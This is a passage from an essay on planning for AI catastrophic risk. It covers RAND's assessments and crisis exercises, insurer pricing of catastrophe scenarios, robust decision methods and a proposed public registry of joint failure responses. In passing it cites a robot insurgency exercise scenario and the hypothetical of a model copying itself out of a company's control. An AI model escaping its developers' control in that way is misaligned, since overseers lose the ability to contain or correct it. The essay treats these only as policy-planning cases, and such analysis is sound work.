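
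### Scenarios that people have already used

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, including Robert Lempert, carried out at RAND. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), summarises what researchers know about six threats, including AI and asteroid impacts. It advises the government to adapt its planning to uncertainties that no research will resolve. The report is complete, but it summarises the risks and does not take the next step of testing policies against them.

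RAND has also run exercises in which people respond to an AI crisis. Rich Girven reports that in about a year the team held 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies about 13 people per session. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, in *Infinite Potential*, report on the sessions that used a robot insurgency scenario.

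The purpose of the exercises is to find out which decisions, abilities and plans a government would need, and they can do this without any probability. They can also reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act. But nine scenarios are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in a simulation, and the players' reactions don't show what would happen if a government carried out their decisions.

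### Asking insurers to price a story

American insurers already estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. In one recent exercise, a federal terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate losses from a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The programme specified the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, and the wind direction.

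Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing the same for AI catastrophes, over and over:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 people on the New York subway.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
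3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch real events and revise their estimates.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an overall figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure, then writes another story.

The overall figure is the sum of each story's frequency times its cost. Suppose underwriters give one story a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of $2 trillion, and another a chance of 1 in 500 and a loss of $50 billion. The expected yearly loss is $200 million + $100 million = $300 million. An analyst who used only past events would have put both at zero. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this is the main problem with AI, because people haven't yet imagined many of the things that could go wrong. Each new story identifies one more. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently.

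The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent than it seems, because insurers only had to estimate losses, which is fairly ordinary work for them when the scenario is described precisely. Estimating the probability is the part people disagree about, and the Institute of Medicine committee discouraged assigning probabilities to individual scenarios.

Detail makes this harder, because somebody has to judge how many unwritten stories each written one represents. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, while the chance of a similar bomb somewhere is much higher. Detail can also make an event feel more likely, as it apparently did when AI Impacts named loss of control as the cause of a catastrophe. The total also leaves out everything nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues support their case with a mathematical model of the process, not with a trial in which underwriters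 priced AI stories.

### Proposals for robust methods

Several authors want governments to choose AI policies with robust decision making, which tests options across many simulated futures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that governments already list the abilities they would need in different emergency scenarios, as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency does. Doing this for AI would produce a list far too long to afford. The paper suggests favouring abilities that are useful in many futures, adding cheap protection against the worst ones, and revising the choice when agreed warning signs appear.

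*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises agencies to prepare for a range of futures, including ones in which powerful AI arrives soon. It argues that plans for difficult scenarios often work well in easier ones. That is true of a trained emergency team, but not of measures such as strict controls on AI, which would be expensive if AI turned out to be safe.

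*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most concrete proposal, a public registry of scenarios in which a failure involves several organisations. AI companies already have rules for when to hold back their own models, but they have no shared plan for such failures. One example is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. In the registry, companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

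The registry suits deep uncertainty because people can say what they would do without agreeing on how likely they are to have to do it. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avert a climate disaster by jointly contributing enough money. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough. Publishing everyone's planned response would remove some of that uncertainty, although it wouldn't show where the danger begins. Companies may resist, because a public trigger limits their freedom and a false alarm is costly.

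Existing AI laws are vague about what would trigger a revision. Kolt and colleagues note that the European Union can change parts of its AI Act as conditions change, but that it is unclear what information would lead it to add a system to the high-risk list or remove one. They don't consider this entirely a defect, since detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But with triggers this vague, nobody knows in advance when an adaptive plan will change.

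All of these recommend robust methods or parts of them, but none compares AI policies across thousands of futures. The main obstacle is that nobody has a simulation model of what a testing law or a slowdown would do to the behaviour of very capable AI. Water planners on the Colorado River, by contrast, could calculate how a reservoir would behave in a drought, even though they couldn't say how likely the drought was. Growiec and Prettner model growth and extinction, but they represent safety policy only as a payment that removes the risk.

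An analyst could build one model on the sceptics' assumptions and another on the concerned camp's, then run every policy through both. This could identify policies that do acceptably in both models, though it wouldn't show which camp is right. Both camps would first have to accept that the models represented their views fairly.
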